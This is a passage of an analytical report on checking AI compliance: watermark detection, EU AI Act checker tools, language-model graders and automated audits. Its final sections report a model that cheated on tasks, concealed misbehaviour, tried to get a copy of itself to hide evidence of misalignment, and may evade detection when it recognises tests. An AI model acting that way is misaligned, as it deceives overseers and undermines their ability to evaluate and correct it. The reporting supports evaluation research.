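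The same problem affects the trend. Conformance was 3.2 per cent in repositories created before the standard's publication and 19.9 per cent in those created afterwards. If the 1,703 repositories were all new and each supplied one conforming plugin, removing them would cut the later figure to 6.9 per cent, so conformance would have doubled rather than risen sixfold. As Sahu acknowledges, a repository's creation date is also a poor guide to the age of its manifest. The rate was 9.3 per cent among repositories updated since publication and 10.4 per cent among those updated in the last 30 days of the study. Sahu calls these comparisons independent and treats their agreement as evidence that adoption is accelerating, but they overlap heavily, since every repository updated in the last 30 days is also in the group updated since publication. Adoption has very likely risen, but the study can't establish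 how fast.

### Plugins with the same names

Even if every author added the missing line and moved the manifest to the right place, users would still encounter duplicate names, which the standard does not address. Of the 31,901 plugins that offer skills, commands or other named abilities, 81 per cent share at least one of those names with another plugin. The most widely shared name, "code-reviewer", appears in plugins from 300 different repository owners. Some of the overlap comes from organisations copying their own work, but 74 per cent of plugins share a name with a plugin from a different owner.

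If a user installs two plugins that each contain a skill called "code-reviewer", the standard does not specify which one the agent will run. One company adds the plugin's name to every skill to tell them apart, while another company's agent took the first match it found. The same two plugins can therefore behave differently on different agents, although the standard was meant to let plugins run anywhere. A validator cannot detect this because it examines each plugin separately, and both can be valid.

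The 81 per cent counts a plugin if any other plugin in the collection uses the same name, even if nobody has installed the two together. It therefore does not measure how often users run into such conflicts, and it would tend to rise in a larger collection. Measuring the rate of actual conflicts would require data on which plugins people install together. The working group declined a proposal for a common way of identifying a plugin's parts. One participant in the discussion called the gap "an intentional omission" and argued that a rule would impose too much on the makers of agents. Sahu answers that leaving the choice to each maker gives up the portability that the standard was meant to provide.

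### From packaging to safety

Rules closer to safety are usually harder to check, even when the evidence is in a file. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) searched 6,145 public files that configure coding agents for limits on what the agent may do, such as which tools it may use. Its search program found limits in fewer than 1 per cent of the files, but it correctly identified only 31 cases, and Madatha calls it fragile. The program could easily have missed some limits because different agents write them in different formats, whereas the plugin standard gives everyone the same format. Users can also restrict an agent through settings outside these files.

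The machine-readable marking that Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires is a better test. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. A program can check whether an image carries a known type of mark. Judging whether the mark is robust enough requires testing many altered copies of many images, and someone has to decide how many failures are acceptable.

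### Fifty image generators before the law applied

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested fifty image generators more than a year before the marking duty took effect, so their results are a baseline, not a compliance rate. Ten of the systems came from companies that use their own models, such as OpenAI and Google. Fifteen were apps and websites that used other companies' models through a paid or free connection, fifteen were products that did not disclose their model, and ten were on Hugging Face. The researchers made at least two images with each system, including one of a PhD student and a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, or of a flood in Maastricht if the system refused the Trump request.

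They then looked for three kinds of machine-readable mark. Metadata is information stored in the file beside the picture. An invisible watermark is a pattern in the pixels that software can detect. A digital fingerprint is a code calculated from the picture that a program can compare with a database. They also read each company's documentation and any available source code.

The study found some machine-readable marking in 19 of the 50 systems, or 38 per cent. The rate falls to 28 per cent without the five systems that marked only some of their images. Eight of the ten companies with their own models marked images, compared with eleven of the other forty systems. The sample counts a small phone app and ChatGPT equally, so the share of all AI images that carried a mark may have been much higher than 38 per cent.

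Of the fifty systems, twelve used metadata, which people can easily remove, and eight used invisible watermarks. Only Google's Gemini had both. The EU's later code on marking has two layers for images, signed metadata and a watermark. On the evidence the researchers found, at most one of the fifty systems would have passed that test.

The results for visible labels also depend on the definition. Nine systems put a visible label on the deepfake, but five of them let users remove it, for example by paying for a subscription. Rijsbosch and colleagues count only the other four, which they report as 8 per cent, because they read the law as requiring a label inside the image. But Hamit (2026) explains in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* that the labelling duty applies to whoever uses the system professionally to publish a deepfake. People who use AI for purely personal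 purposes are exempt. A customer can therefore label a generator's unlabelled image before publishing it, so the 8 per cent is a weak guide to whether publishers would comply.

The measured rate for machine-readable marks may be too low. The researchers could detect only two kinds of invisible watermark, because a detector has to match the method that made the mark. They found six undisclosed watermarks, all because the systems used a well-known open-source method. They would have missed watermarks made with a private method. Some systems also had no download button, and saving the image another way may have removed its metadata.

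### After 2 December 2026

No comparable count seems to have appeared since the marking duty took effect. The June review *AI Watermarking* (2026) describes marking as limited but growing, and most common for images. Text marking has since expanded. Anthropic announced in August that every Claude model released after the start of the month would mark its text, and Google has marked text from Gemini since 2024, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026). TikTok says more than three billion videos carry AI labels, but an adoption rate can't be calculated from that figure because nobody knows how many AI-made videos are unlabeled.

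Now that the grace period for older systems has ended, a new study of the same fifty systems could come much closer to measuring compliance if it excluded any no longer available in the EU. The researchers would have to generate new images and keep the original files, because an unmarked picture found online may be older than the rules or may have lost its mark after it was made.

The European Commission says on its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page that enforcement will focus on whether companies adhere to the code. As with the code for general-purpose models, a company can also comply by other means, so a researcher could not fail a system just because it lacked the two layers. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

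The code requires only a watermark for plain text, because plain text cannot carry metadata, and no mark for very short text. For reliability, providers must demonstrate low error rates on varied samples, including other companies' content. For robustness, the marking must survive changes such as screenshots, resizing and translation, according to the law firm PLMJ. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies may rely on their own documented tests, which the authorities can review. An outsider can run a detector, but can't tell from one result whether a company's error rates are low enough.

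### What a detector can establish

Signed metadata gives the clearest positive result. The main standard, C2PA, comes from a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and Google, and binds an image file to a signed record of its origin and edits. If the signature is valid, a program can establish who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. The record may still be inaccurate, because a signer can sign a false statement. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) therefore claims too much when it treats the signature as assurance that the information is accurate. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) more carefully describes these records as signals about origin, not proof that an image is authentic.

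If an image has no C2PA record, a detector can establish almost nothing about where it came from. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, conversion to another format and most uploads remove these records. An image without one may be a photograph, the output of a generator that doesn't use C2PA, or an image that lost its record when someone posted it on social media.

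An invisible watermark is harder to remove, but detecting one in text is a matter of probability. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a simplified version of the method that Google and Anthropic use, a secret key gives each possible next token a value of 0 or 1, with equal chance. The model draws several suitable tokens and favours those with a 1. The detector uses the same key to calculate the share of tokens with a 1. In unmarked text this share averages 0.5, and for a text of *n* tokens its standard deviation, the usual size of a chance departure from the average, is

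0.5 / √*n*

For 200 tokens, the standard deviation of the share is about 0.035. If the detector flags any text with a share of 0.6 or more, it will wrongly flag about one in 350 unmarked texts of 200 tokens, and about one in ten of 50 tokens. The operator can choose a stricter limit, but the detector will then miss more marked texts. Even at the lower error rate, a million human-written texts of 200 tokens would lead to about 2,800 false accusations. OpenAI raised this kind of concern in 2024 when it explained why it had not released a text watermark it had built.

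The method also needs the model to have several suitable tokens to choose from. Code often allows only one, which leaves little room for a watermark. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of Google's method on two models whose weights anyone can download. The watermark had no measurable effect on the quality of prose. On code, it lowered one model's correctness by three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's. But the detector did little better than chance on code, so a provider could mark all its code as the law requires and still fail an outside test.

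These results concern the general method, not the versions that Google and Anthropic run. When Nemecek and colleagues wrote, no public tool could test those versions, although Anthropic had promised one. Without the secret key, an outsider cannot distinguish text that has no watermark from text with a watermark that the detector can't read. The lack of a public detector also means that exaggerated claims about removing watermarks go untested. A tool that supposedly removes Anthropic's watermark gained more than 10,000 endorsements on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

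Anthropic promised that it adds no hidden characters to the generated text. Anyone can check this by inspecting the characters, and so far the promise has held. Outsiders can't verify its other promise, that the watermark identifies no user, by inspecting the text. If a company gave each customer a separate key, it could trace a text by finding which key matched, and the text would look the same to everyone else. Only someone with access to the company's key records could rule this out.

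A detected watermark is good evidence that a model handled the text at some point, provided the text is long enough and the detector's error rate is known. Even a correct detection does not establish that the model wrote the text, because a person's article may carry the watermark after Claude corrects it. Light editing usually leaves the mark in place, but rephrasing may remove it, even from a text that Claude wrote entirely.

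Regulators can obtain more evidence than outsiders can. Under the European Union's amended law, the AI Office may order companies it supervises to give it access to their systems and explain how they work, and it may inspect their premises. It could ask for the same text with and without the watermark, the detector's settings, and the records of how the company assigns its keys. It could then judge whether the company's marking works, which nobody can establish by scanning published text.

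## Automated checks of legal and organisational duties

Schema validation works because the rule is exact and the evidence is a public file. Many duties in the EU AI Act are less exact and can't be verified from a public file. Article 14, for example, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. There is no agreed measure of "effectively", and no single file can show whether the oversight meets that standard. Companies, universities and the European Commission still offer programs that check compliance with the Act.

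### What would settle the question

The evidence that would settle a dispute about a duty depends on the duty. The table ranks several articles of the Act from the easiest for a program to check to the hardest.

| What would settle it | Examples from the AI Act | What a program can do |
|---|---|---|
| A file | Article 53: publish a summary of the data used to train a general-purpose model | Confirm that the summary exists and follows the official template |
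| A test of the model or system | Article 15: make a high-risk system accurate, robust and secure | Attack the system many times and count how often it fails |
| Internal records | Article 9: manage risks throughout the system's life; Article 17: run a quality management system | Search the records for gaps, if the company gives access |
| Judgement | Article 5: prohibited practices; Article 6: which systems are high-risk | Ask the user questions and apply simple rules to the answers |

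Most articles belong in more than one row. A program can find a training-data summary, but someone has to judge whether it meets Article 53's requirement to be "sufficiently detailed". A program can also measure how often an attack succeeds, but Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness without specifying a number. For Article 14, an inspector could look for a stop button in the system and for records of staff using it, but would still have to judge whether the staff understood what they were supervising.

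The judgement in the last row also comes first legally, because Articles 9 to 15 apply only to high-risk systems. A developer who misclassifies a system under Article 6 may check those seven articles unnecessarily or wrongly skip them. Legislators have postponed the high-risk rules, so for now a program that checks Articles 9 to 15 mostly measures how ready a company is, and a failed check is not yet a violation.

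### Twelve compliance checkers

In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined the tools that a small developer without a lawyer would find online. They collected 45 and kept 12 that were open to the public, performed an assessment, had a reasonable number of users and followed the final text of the law. One of the 12 had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, and another is the European Commission's own checker.

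The tools work in four ways. Six are branching questionnaires, in which each answer determines the next question. Two ask everyone the same list of questions. Two are chatbots. The last two are technical tools, which analyse a model's test results or documentation and don't rely on the user's answers.

The researchers recorded which of 18 articles each tool covers. Ten of the 12 tools cover the classification rules in Articles 5 and 6, but only four or five cover each duty in Articles 9 to 15. None of the branching questionnaires, including the Commission's, covers any of those seven articles. Only three tools cover the assessment of effects on fundamental rights (Article 27), and only three cover registration (Article 49).

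The tools do best on the questions that need the most judgement. A questionnaire can cover Article 6 because the user makes the judgements, such as whether the system counts as biometric identification. Tao and colleagues did not see any tool check whether a user's answers were complete or consistent before it gave a result. A questionnaire can't cover Articles 9 to 15 this way, because a few questions can't replace a company's data, logs and test results.

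Even for classification, a badly worded question can produce a false fail. The Act prohibits the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions. The question in one checker mentions only "real-time biometric identification", and the checker classifies every system that uses it as prohibited. A private company with a lawful system could continue only by falsely answering that none of the listed practices applied. Another checker avoids the problem by mentioning public places and law enforcement in its question.

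To compare the results, the researchers wrote six fictional cases, one for each main branch of the law:

- an employer that reads its workers' emotions (prohibited);
- software that ranks job applicants (high-risk);
- a shop's chatbot (transparency duties);
- a provider of a general-purpose model;
- a spam filter (minimal risk);
- a model used only for research (outside the Act).

Entering all six into the eight questionnaires produced 48 reports. Every tool's reports covered the level of risk and the resulting duties. Only four of the eight tools identified the user's role, although a company that builds a system has different duties from one that merely uses it.

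On average, 65 per cent of the sentences in a report contained a hedge, meaning one of 213 words and phrases that mark a statement as uncertain or conditional. The share was between 13 and 23 per cent in the scientific texts for which linguists compiled the list. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is rough, because legal duties often depend on facts the tool doesn't have. The highest rate, 92 per cent, also comes from a tool whose reports average about three sentences. Their more useful criticism is that the reports don't separate facts the user could supply from conditions in the law itself. A report could contain just as many hedges and be far more helpful if it stated its current conclusion, the missing fact and how that fact would change the answer.

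A different problem with the chatbots was that their answers could change for the same system. In one conversation, a chatbot classified a system as prohibited, then changed this to high-risk when the user objected. The second answer was correct, but a user who objected to a correct answer might also get it changed. In another test, a chatbot given the same prompt wrongly classified a system as prohibited when running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and correctly classified it as high-risk when running on GPT-5. A company's result could therefore change because the chatbot's owner switched models, even if the company's system and the law stayed the same.

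The study does not establish how often the checkers are wrong, because Tao and colleagues did not determine a correct legal answer for every report. That answer can depend on details that a short fictional case leaves out. A chatbot can also get credit for covering an article by discussing it when asked, so coverage means less than it may seem to. Tao and colleagues advise treating the tools as a first orientation, not as evidence of compliance. That seems right for a small developer, and it matters more for a researcher who might want to run a checker on thousands of companies and count the passes.

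### From legal principles to benchmark scores

COMPL-AI, one of the two technical tools, tests the model itself. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) started from six ethical principles in the Act's introductory text, such as transparency and technical robustness. They collected the legal requirements related to each principle, translated them into technical requirements, and chose benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to measure these. For example, the principle of robustness led to a requirement that models resist cyberattacks, and one benchmark for this tests whether a model keeps to rules it has been given.

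They ran the benchmarks on 12 language models. Smaller models generally scored poorly on robustness and safety, and almost all the models had trouble with diversity and fairness. A later survey, *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), counts about 27 benchmarks and reports that none of the models fully met the Act's requirements.

That conclusion is too strong, because the Act sets no pass mark on any of these benchmarks. COMPL-AI also combines the duties for high-risk systems with those for general-purpose models, so it can lower a model's score for failing a duty its provider doesn't have. Guldimann and colleagues label each requirement with the category it comes from, so that users can select the relevant ones. They state that their results have no legal force.

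Some of the Act's requirements are lost when it is turned into technical tests. Its principles call for "appropriate traceability and explainability", but Guldimann and colleagues point out that researchers lack suitable tools for measuring a model's explainability, and that "appropriate" doesn't specify how explainable a model should be. INSAIT, the Bulgarian research institute that helped to build COMPL-AI, says copyright and user privacy are also hard to benchmark. The survey's summary lists no technical requirement under human agency. Tao and colleagues nevertheless count COMPL-AI as covering Article 14 on human oversight, which is another reason not to treat coverage as proof that a tool can check a duty.

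The total score therefore covers only the parts of the law for which benchmarks exist. It also measures only the model, but many of the Act's duties fall on the company, and a company with no risk management could still have a high-scoring model. Benchmark scores can also be unreliable, because developers can train for the tests and some models recognise when they are being tested.

COMPL-AI was still publicly available when Tao and colleagues checked in September 2025. Its comparison of 12 models dates from 2024 and is no guide to the models now in use. Its mapping of requirements to benchmarks is still valuable, because readers can see which benchmark was chosen for each requirement and propose another if they disagree.

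### Language models as graders

When checking a duty requires reading documents, a language model might read them instead of a lawyer. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models do this. Companies rarely publish the technical documentation of high-risk systems, so the researchers had a language model write 120 excerpts of documentation for fictional ones. For each excerpt, the model described a system, planned whether and how the system would breach one of five articles (9, 10, 12, 14 or 15), and then wrote the text. Three people from a team of six lawyers, law graduates and law students rated each excerpt's probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Ten language models then scored the same excerpts.

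Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts' median scores, differing by more than one point on only 7 of the 120 excerpts. Its weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.86. The experts agreed less with one another, scoring 0.65 on a related measure. For one credit-scoring system, one expert gave a 1 and the other two gave a 5.

The result suggests that models can apply these articles to a written description much as a small panel of legally trained people would. It doesn't show that Gemini is more reliable than a lawyer, because the two measures differ and the median of three scores is easier to match than a single expert's score, since it smooths out individual quirks.

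Some models were too lenient. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 54 per cent of the excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2 per cent lower, so a regulator who relied on it would get many false passes. Telling GPT-4o, another lenient model, to be harsh and critical made it less lenient, but it then matched the experts less well on every other measure.

The task was also easier than a real assessment because the model that wrote the excerpts had instructions to include the breach, whereas a company writing its own documentation can leave the problem out. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) set out what information an automated inspector needs. The information must cover everything relevant to the law, be up to date, and be verifiable if it comes from outside suppliers. If it fails any of these requirements, the inspector can pass a system that doesn't comply,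 however well it reasons. They describe verification as an open problem when the inspector can't see the data or model.

Models can also disagree when they are given the whole file. In *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?*, Abrokwah and Ghaleb (2026) had four fairly small language models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, check 95 workflows, which are files that tell GitHub how to build and test software automatically. They drew up 30 criteria from GitHub's documentation, such as whether job names are clear and whether the workflow grants more permissions than it needs. These criteria cover good software practice, not AI safety. Each model answered yes, no or not applicable to every criterion for every workflow, a total of 2,850 questions per model.

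All four models agreed on 27 per cent of the questions, three of the four agreed on another 39 per cent, and they were split on the remaining 35 per cent. The models' overall kappa was 0.28, compared with 0.91 for the two people who labelled Hugging Face cards. The researchers then asked GPT-5 to settle the splits, but for 27 of the 30 criteria, the five models still reached no consensus on at least one case.

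Many of the disagreements were about whether a criterion applied. One criterion requires a workflow to validate its inputs. Some workflows have no inputs, and models often marked these as violations when the right answer was "not applicable". Larger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Models also gave different answers about whether every workflow needs a security scan. That depends on what the project is for, which the file doesn't show, so even a better model should report that it can't tell.

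GPT-5 agreed with the majority in 564 of the 988 disputed cases. The researchers reviewed 79 of the other 424 by hand and left out the rest. They credit GPT-5 with reducing manual work by 81 per cent, but that figure comes from reviewing 79 cases instead of 424. They also give two figures for GPT-5's accuracy on disputed cases, 87 per cent and 48 per cent, based on different sets of labels, and don't reconcile them.

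The study's compliance rates should be read with similar care. Abrokwah and Ghaleb calculate a rate of 38 per cent by dividing 1,079 passes by all 2,850 questions, but they also report that 43 per cent of the evaluations were "not applicable". If the same share holds for the final verdicts, excluding those cases would raise the rate to about 66 per cent. They also conclude that fewer than 10 per cent of workflows follow even the most common practices, but by their own count all 95 workflows met the criterion on handling failures. They report this result as 9 per cent, apparently because they divided by the wrong total. That error arose after the grading, so careful human graders would not have prevented it.

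### A comparison with human auditors

The best evidence for automation comes from inside companies, where a program can read the logs. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) turned Articles 9 to 15 and parts of a few others into 43 pass-or-fail tests. Some tests run before every release and others while the system is in use. Each result goes into a record with the article it concerns, so an auditor can look it up.

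Where the law gives no number, the company has to declare one and justify it. For robustness, the required pass rate is

required rate = max(*floor*, *baseline* − *δ*)

The baseline is the rate the provider claims in its documentation, *δ* is the largest drop the provider will tolerate, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, an official standard. Suppose the provider claims that its system resists 95 per cent of attacks, *δ* is 3 points, and the floor is 90 per cent. The system must then resist at least 92 per cent. If the provider had claimed only 85 per cent, the system would need to resist at least 90 per cent. A lower claim makes the test easier, as a vague framework does, and only the floor limits how easy it can become.

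Paul and Nandy tried the tests on two systems that companies were already using. One, which they classed as high-risk, was a chatbot that answered 12,000 queries a day for a regulated advisory service. The other generated marketing text. A team of lawyers and engineers had audited both by hand and found eight problems in the chatbot and four in the text generator. The automated tests found all twelve. For the chatbot, they took 18 hours of work, compared with 72 for the manual audit.

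The main advantage of frequent checks is that they catch changes early, as one of the chatbot's problems shows. The company rebuilt the chatbot's searchable document collection three times in six weeks without reassessing the risks. By then, the share of answers with invented content had risen from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent. A test that compares the current documents with those at the last assessment caught the first rebuild, but the company's quarterly manual audits could have missed the change for months. Marino and Lane argue more generally that modern systems change so often that a human assessment may be out of date by the time it is finished.

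The comparison covers only 12 problems, and finding all 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 78 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Paul and Nandy give no count of false alarms, so readers can't calculate how often a sound system would fail. They also don't report whether they finalised the 43 tests before seeing the auditors' findings. The 18 hours seem to exclude the time spent writing the tests and connecting them to the company's systems.

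The marketing generator is classed as a limited-risk system, but three of its four problems concern Articles 10, 11 and 15, which apply only to high-risk systems. These problems may be real weaknesses, but they aren't breaches of those articles. The fourth problem, a missing machine-readable mark, concerns a duty that does apply to the generator.

The verdict can also depend on a declared number. The chatbot's staff reviewed 50 of its 12,000 daily answers. Paul and Nandy wanted a sample large enough to detect a 5 per cent deviation in quality with 95 per cent confidence, and by their test 50 was far too few. If "detect" means seeing at least one bad answer when 5 per cent are bad, 59 answers would be enough, and the company nearly met the target. If it means estimating the share of bad answers to within 5 points, the company would need about 370. Neither figure appears in Article 14. Writing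 the rule as code improves on an auditor's unexplained opinion because it makes such choices visible, but someone still has to make them.

The tests leave out the quality management system (Article 17), the formal conformity assessment (Article 43) and registration (Article 49), which Paul and Nandy describe as organisational matters. The tests also assume that someone has already classified the system under Article 6, which Paul and Nandy describe as a legal judgement. So even a program with full access to a company's systems does not cover these matters, which are roughly where the online questionnaires begin.

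### If compliance becomes cheap

Marino and colleagues cite estimates that assessing one high-risk system can take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500. This burden falls hardest on small companies and limits what legislators can reasonably demand. Requiring a new assessment after every update might be reasonable if a program did most of the work overnight, but not if each assessment took a team of lawyers several days.

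In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI, but agree that better AI will make many rules cheaper to follow. AI agents could run safety tests, write transparency reports, watch for incidents and track changes in the law. Legislators who assume today's costs will therefore overestimate the burden of a rule that takes effect in a few years.

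Their most original proposal is an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a law until a program can do most of the compliance work. Their example is a bill against exporting the weights of models that would substantially help an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. It would take effect a month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated test could identify such models. To qualify, the test could wrongly flag at most 1 per cent of harmless models, miss at most 1 per cent of dangerous ones, and cost at most $10,000 per model.

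O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that a company which properly uses an approved program could face fewer inspections or be presumed to comply. This would give companies a strong reason to adopt the program, but also a reason to give it misleading information. They would deny protection to companies that do so, which requires someone to detect the misleading information. Tao and colleagues warn that as professional-looking compliance documents become easier to produce, auditors may find it harder to spot inaccurate ones.

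Automation wouldn't lower every compliance cost. A program can't guard a data centre or shorten a compulsory six-month wait before a company releases a model's weights, and some safety tests need people to attack the model. Human judgement may also continue to take a lot of time. People spent 14 of the 18 hours on the chatbot reviewing problems that the program had flagged. Automation had reduced everything else to four hours, so further savings would have to come from flagging fewer problems or spending less time reviewing them.

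With a trigger, models may become able to help build a pathogen before any program can reliably identify such models, and the law would not yet be in force when people needed it. O'Keefe and Frazier accept this risk and conclude that the value of a trigger depends on whether legislators worry more about regulating too early or too late. For a law meant to prevent pandemics, waiting seems hard to justify, and a subsidy for small companies would address the cost more directly. A trigger makes more sense for rules on routine paperwork, where a delay does little harm.

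### Correcting for a check's mistakes

Researchers can estimate an adoption rate with a program that is sometimes wrong if they know how often it fails compliant cases and how often it passes non-compliant ones. The program's *sensitivity* is the share of compliant cases it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of non-compliant cases it fails.

Let *p* be the true rate of compliance and *a* the share of cases that pass the check. Write *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity. The passes come from two groups. Compliant cases make up a share *p* of the total, and the check passes a share *Se* of them. Non-compliant cases make up 1 − *p*, and the check wrongly passes a share 1 − *Sp* of those. So

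*a* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *p*)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms with *p* gives

*a* = (1 − *Sp*) + *p*(*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

and therefore

*p* = (*a* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

The formula works only if *Se* and *Sp* add up to more than 1, that is, if the check is more likely to pass a compliant case than a non-compliant one.

If 10 per cent of developers pass a check with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the true compliance rate is 0.05 divided by 0.85, or about 5.9 per cent. Among 1,000 developers, about 59 comply, and the check passes 53 of them. It also passes 47 of the 941 that don't comply. Only about 53 per cent of the passes are correct, although the check is right in about 95 per cent of all cases. Almost all of the 900 fails are correct, since only about six of those developers comply.

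These errors matter most when compliance is rare, because even a small share of a large non-compliant group can outnumber the compliant one. A researcher could use this check to report correctly that compliance is low, but a customer who chose a supplier because it had passed would have only slightly better than even odds of getting one that complies.

The result also depends heavily on the specificity. If it were 0.98 instead of 0.95, the true rate of compliance would be 9.1 per cent. If it were 0.90, the true rate would be zero, because false passes alone would account for the 10 per cent. Researchers usually have to estimate the specificity from a sample. If they run the check on 100 developers known not to comply and it wrongly passes five, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the false-pass rate is about 1.6 to 11 per cent. The rate of compliance could then be anything from zero to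 about 9.5 per cent, even if the sensitivity is known exactly and the check has covered every developer.

The known cases must also resemble the ones the researchers want to judge. Error rates from the fictional excerpts in *AIReg-Bench* would not apply to documents that companies write to make a good impression. None of the studies of checkers, graders and pipelines described here reports both sensitivity and specificity for real companies. Paul and Nandy's comparison comes closest on specificity, since the program detected all 12 known problems, but it gives no figure for sensitivity.

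The same arithmetic applies to O'Keefe and Frazier's trigger. Suppose 1 in 100 of the models that companies submit could help engineer a pathogen, and the test misses 1 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, the most the proposal permits. Of 10,000 models, 100 are dangerous and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so half of the flagged models are harmless. Under the proposal, each result would come with a summary that a person can review, which would help.

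Showing that the test is this accurate would be harder still. To be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous models, the Secretary of Commerce would need to see it identify about 300 of them without a miss, and there may not be that many. People would first have to establish by other means that each model was dangerous, and they currently rely heavily on the slow expert evaluations that the test is supposed to replace.

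## Passing the checks and being safe

Suppose a check makes no mistakes, so that every developer it passes really does comply. Customers and legislators will usually want to conclude something further, namely that the developer's systems are now safer. That conclusion needs five more premises:

1. The standard covers the hazards that cause most of the harm.
2. The tests it requires measure those hazards well.
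3. The developer passed by improving the system, not by learning the test.
4. The system people use is still the one that passed.
5. Systems that are safe separately are also safe together.

The inference can be weak even if each premise is plausible. If each has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones above it hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Compliance can still be useful when a premise is false, since a standard that covers half the hazards may reduce the harm from that half. But compliance alone is then not a good reason to call the system safe.

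### What the standard and its tests miss

In June 2026, METR (2026) judged that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. METR also noted that the model cheated on tasks and concealed misbehaviour. In incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. None of this counts towards the threshold, which concerns only what a model is able to do. METR deliberately concentrated on ability because it thinks ability is the main limit on the risk of catastrophe from current models. That is sensible for judging catastrophic risk, but a company that wants an agent to handle its accounts also needs to know whether the model deceives people.

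Even when a standard covers the right property, the test may measure it badly. OpenAI found this when it audited two widely used coding benchmarks. These benchmarks are not safety standards, but OpenAI uses such results in its safety decisions. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real open-source projects. A model receives the code and a description of a fault, and its fix must pass tests the model can't see. OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024 to remove faulty problems from an earlier version, and three experts reviewed each problem.

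OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faults remained. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an older model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent, mostly tests that reject correct fixes. For example, one problem's tests require a function name that its description never mentions. That is about 82 flawed problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, even if the 362 unaudited problems are all sound.

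OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later retracted this advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review led by AI agents identified 200 broken tasks, and a review by engineers identified 249. Some tests are again too strict, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The best models passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks. If 30 per cent are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 70 per cent, so at least 10 points of the best models' score came from broken tasks.

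The dangerous kind of test error depends on what a company is trying to show. If it wants to show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, a low score helps its case, and a test that rejects correct answers makes the model look safer than it is. If it wants to show that its safeguards work, a high score helps, and the dangerous error is accepting incomplete safeguards.

### Passing by learning the test

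A model can also score well because its training data included the answers. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the SWE-bench Verified problems or their solutions. This can happen without cheating, because the problems come from public code that many developers use for training. But Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions during the test from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

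METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depends on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On its usual test set-up, METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had evaluated.

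| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though both are based on the same model and the same attempts. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable when measuring whether the model can do the work as instructed. But a model that finds a way around the rules has still shown an ability that may matter for safety.

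METR considers none of the three figures robust, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results shared by OpenAI, the model's developer, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the report. METR writes that it changed no conclusions as a result, but advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

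In this case the model gamed the test. A developer can create a similar problem by training a model until it no longer shows signs of misbehaviour, because the model may learn to hide them. METR commends OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, since doing so would push the model to conceal its intentions there. METR adds that it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. Some models also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. A clean result could therefore come from a better model or from one that hides its faults better. METR believes that outsiders cannot tell these apart with a traditional pre-release test and need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

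### Changes and combinations

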